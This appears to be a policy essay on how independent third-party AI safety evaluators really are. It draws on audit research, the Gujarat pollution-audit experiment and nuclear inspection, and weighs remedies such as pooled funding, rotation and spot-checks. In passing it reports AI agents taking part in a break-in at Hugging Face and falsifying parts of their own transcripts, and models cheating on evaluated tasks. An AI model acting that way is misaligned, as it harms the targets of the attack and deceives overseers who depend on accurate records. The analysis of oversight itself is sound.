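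Car inspections provide better evidence that customers leave strict reviewers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined emissions tests by private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. An AI developer has fewer reviewers to choose from than a driver has garages, and journalists would notice if it dropped a reviewer such as METR. But a developer knows far more about what each reviewer is likely to find than a driver knows about each garage.

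### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, often at fees too low to cover proper measurements. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

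Their sample had 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these spot-checks.

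Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the figure was 59% in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

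Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly under the new one but still filed false readings under the old one, so they knew how to measure pollution. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

It's hard to credit any one part of the new system, because the treated plants got all of them together. Expecting spot-checks or having no client to please might each have been enough to make auditors report honestly, and a decent fee might have helped on its own. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few per group for clear answers. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of spot-checks, so the two effects are hard to separate. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package but weak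 evidence for pooled funding alone.

The package would be less effective for AI than for pollution. A second technician can repeat a smokestack reading a few days later and compare it with a legal limit. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, and there was no legal limit to compare them with. Gujarat's factories also had reason to act on honest reports because the regulator could punish the factories. GovOps cannot punish a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous.

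### Credits, access and personal ties

METR tries hard to avoid depending on developers for money, and says it refuses even donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence. Sacks points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

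Reviewers can give up fees more easily than free computing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face break-in, discloses that METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond the $400,000 of free credits. TNW observed that OpenAI provided the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but METR could hardly have read so many transcripts without them.

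A law could require developers to give reviewers free access, so that reviewers have less reason to feel grateful for it. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers of models with systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access.

OpenAI also controlled much of the Hugging Face investigation. It chose the dates METR would examine and excluded its own inquiry and planned fixes. It could redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR revised some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

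In a footnote, METR acknowledged worrying about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This concern affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. This is the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described in testimony reported by CalMatters, and donations do not relieve it.

METR still published damaging findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. When METR pointed out gaps in the evidence in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data, extending a planned two-day visit to six days. The pressure seems to have affected details and tone more than the main findings, but outsiders can't see what METR left out.

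Reviewers' personal and commercial ties are a separate problem. According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company before its stock market flotation. AEF-1's employment question doesn't cover pending job offers, so the recorded answer was "No". The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about ties from the previous four years.

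Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. thezvi relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Neither shows that Goodfire's work is biased, but a company that might one day sell itself to its client has an unusually strong incentive to stay on good terms with it.

Accenture has a conflict of interest in evaluating Anthropic because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, as NPR pointed out, and a damning safety report could hurt those sales. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position in 2000, when it earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation work itself. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over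 five years. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue.

The September letter on evaluators' conditions, which had more than 200 signatories by October, would rule out some of these arrangements. The signatories want reviewers to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also say no reviewer should have "other significant commercial business" with a frontier developer or accept payment that depends on its findings (AI Evaluator Forum). Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, announced the day the letter came out, appears to break the rule on other business.

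The signatories want companies to give several review organisations equal access and let them publish their disagreements. This would make shopping for a lenient reviewer much less useful, because a lenient report would appear beside stricter ones. OpenAI's choice of four assessors only partly achieves this, because they are mostly examining different questions and there may be few findings to compare.

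### Reviewers inside the company

An embedded reviewer spends months beside the people whose work is under review. This gives the reviewer much better evidence than a week-long visit would, but also more reasons to be lenient. The reviewer may become friends with the staff, hear about a job opening at the company, and start helping to fix the problems. The company also controls the building, the computers and the list of people the reviewer may meet.

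Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is commendably frank about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, decides whether to grant requests for more access during the six-week pilot, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though these are the models for which outsiders most need embedded reviewers.

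Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Another restriction in Apollo's agreement could matter even more. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. But when an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, an employee with bad news might well keep quiet.

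Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits are reasonable, since a company can't let every assessor read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's power to set different terms for each assessor. A developer with this power could shop for favorable reviews without replacing any reviewers, by giving the friendliest one the best access. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

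Anthropic has offered METR broader terms. Six METR employees will get access similar to what Anthropic's own risk team has, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which removes much of the bargaining over each finding. But Anthropic still decides whether METR does another review.

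*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares embedded reviewers to resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own employees at each plant full-time. The plant's operator doesn't choose them, industry fees fund most of the commission's budget, and the commission moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years. AI companies have given reviewers a place inside the company but have not adopted most of these other arrangements.

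### Comparing the remedies

A developer can still choose its reviewer when someone else pays. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it. OpenAI chose METR, but donors pay METR's staff. Under the EU's amended AI Act, the Commission will assign reviewers for some biometric systems, but the developer will still pay them. In Gujarat's experiment, the factory neither chose nor paid its reviewer.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
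|---|---|---|
| Market-rate fees that don't depend on the result | The reviewer can't earn a bonus for good news | The developer can hire someone else next time |
| Pooled funding | The reviewer's income no longer comes directly from the company under review | Who chooses the reviewer, and who controls the pool |
| Assignment by the state | The developer can't pick a lenient reviewer | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |
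| A levy on developers | A developer can't stop paying after a bad report | How to divide the money |
| Rotation | Reviewer and company have less time to become close | New reviewers must learn the systems from scratch |
| Licence revocation | A reviewer that breaks the rules can lose its work | Someone must detect the fault and be willing to act |
| A second reviewer who checks the first | False or careless findings are more likely to come out | Both may share the same blind spots |

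SB 813's rule on fees is easy to follow but forbids only the crudest kind of pressure. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor who writes an unfavourable report may not be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this concern with CNBC, asking from such an auditor's point of view, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators, and Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long term. For now, Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI*). Anthropic can reasonably argue that no pool exists yet. But a pool would barely reduce shopping for reviewers if developers still chose who got paid, because Rowan would still need developers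 to pick it.

If half a dozen companies supplied most of the voluntary contributions, one angry company could also cut the budget sharply by withdrawing. A levy would prevent that. At 0.1% of revenue, it would raise $100 million a year from developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. For comparison, donors committed about $71 million to METR over six months. Money from the surcharge in California's November report would go to CalCompute instead of reviewers.

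Having the state assign reviewers is the most direct way to address developers shopping for a lenient one, but California's report recommends only that the state consider it. Random assignment made sense in Gujarat, where many auditors could do the same job. If only two organisations can assess whether a model evades control, a lottery between them achieves little, and one of them may already be working for the developer. GovOps could draw only from reviewers with no recent ties to the developer, but it would first need enough of them for each kind of risk.

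Rotating reviewers can backfire if the developer picks the successor, because each scheduled change lets it look for a more lenient reviewer without arousing suspicion. In financial auditing, the United States lets listed companies keep the same audit firm indefinitely, but the partner in charge must change every five years. The EU generally requires a new firm after ten years, though member states can allow longer. For AI reviews, replacing a few team members at a time would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole organisation, but the organisation would still want to keep its client.

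The threat of losing a licence works only if GovOps can find out when a reviewer has softened its findings, and it would rarely find out unless somebody repeated the work. Spot-checks could supply the evidence without covering every finding. If a checker repeated one finding in five, chosen at random, and the reviewer had falsified ten, the checker would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified findings. The checker would need the original test records and access to the same version of the model, so the law would have to make developers keep both.

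The body that inspects the reviewers also has to be funded independently. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and funded it mainly through a compulsory charge on those companies. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but they can't dismiss the inspectors. California could copy this without setting up a pool for every review.

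A spot-check can show that a reviewer invented a result or ignored a failed test, but it is less useful for assessing judgement calls, such as whether a model that cheated should count as having completed a task. The checkers may also be close to the people they check. Bak-Coleman notes that a METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. Because the field is so small, the state may have to train some of the checkers itself or recruit them from other industries.
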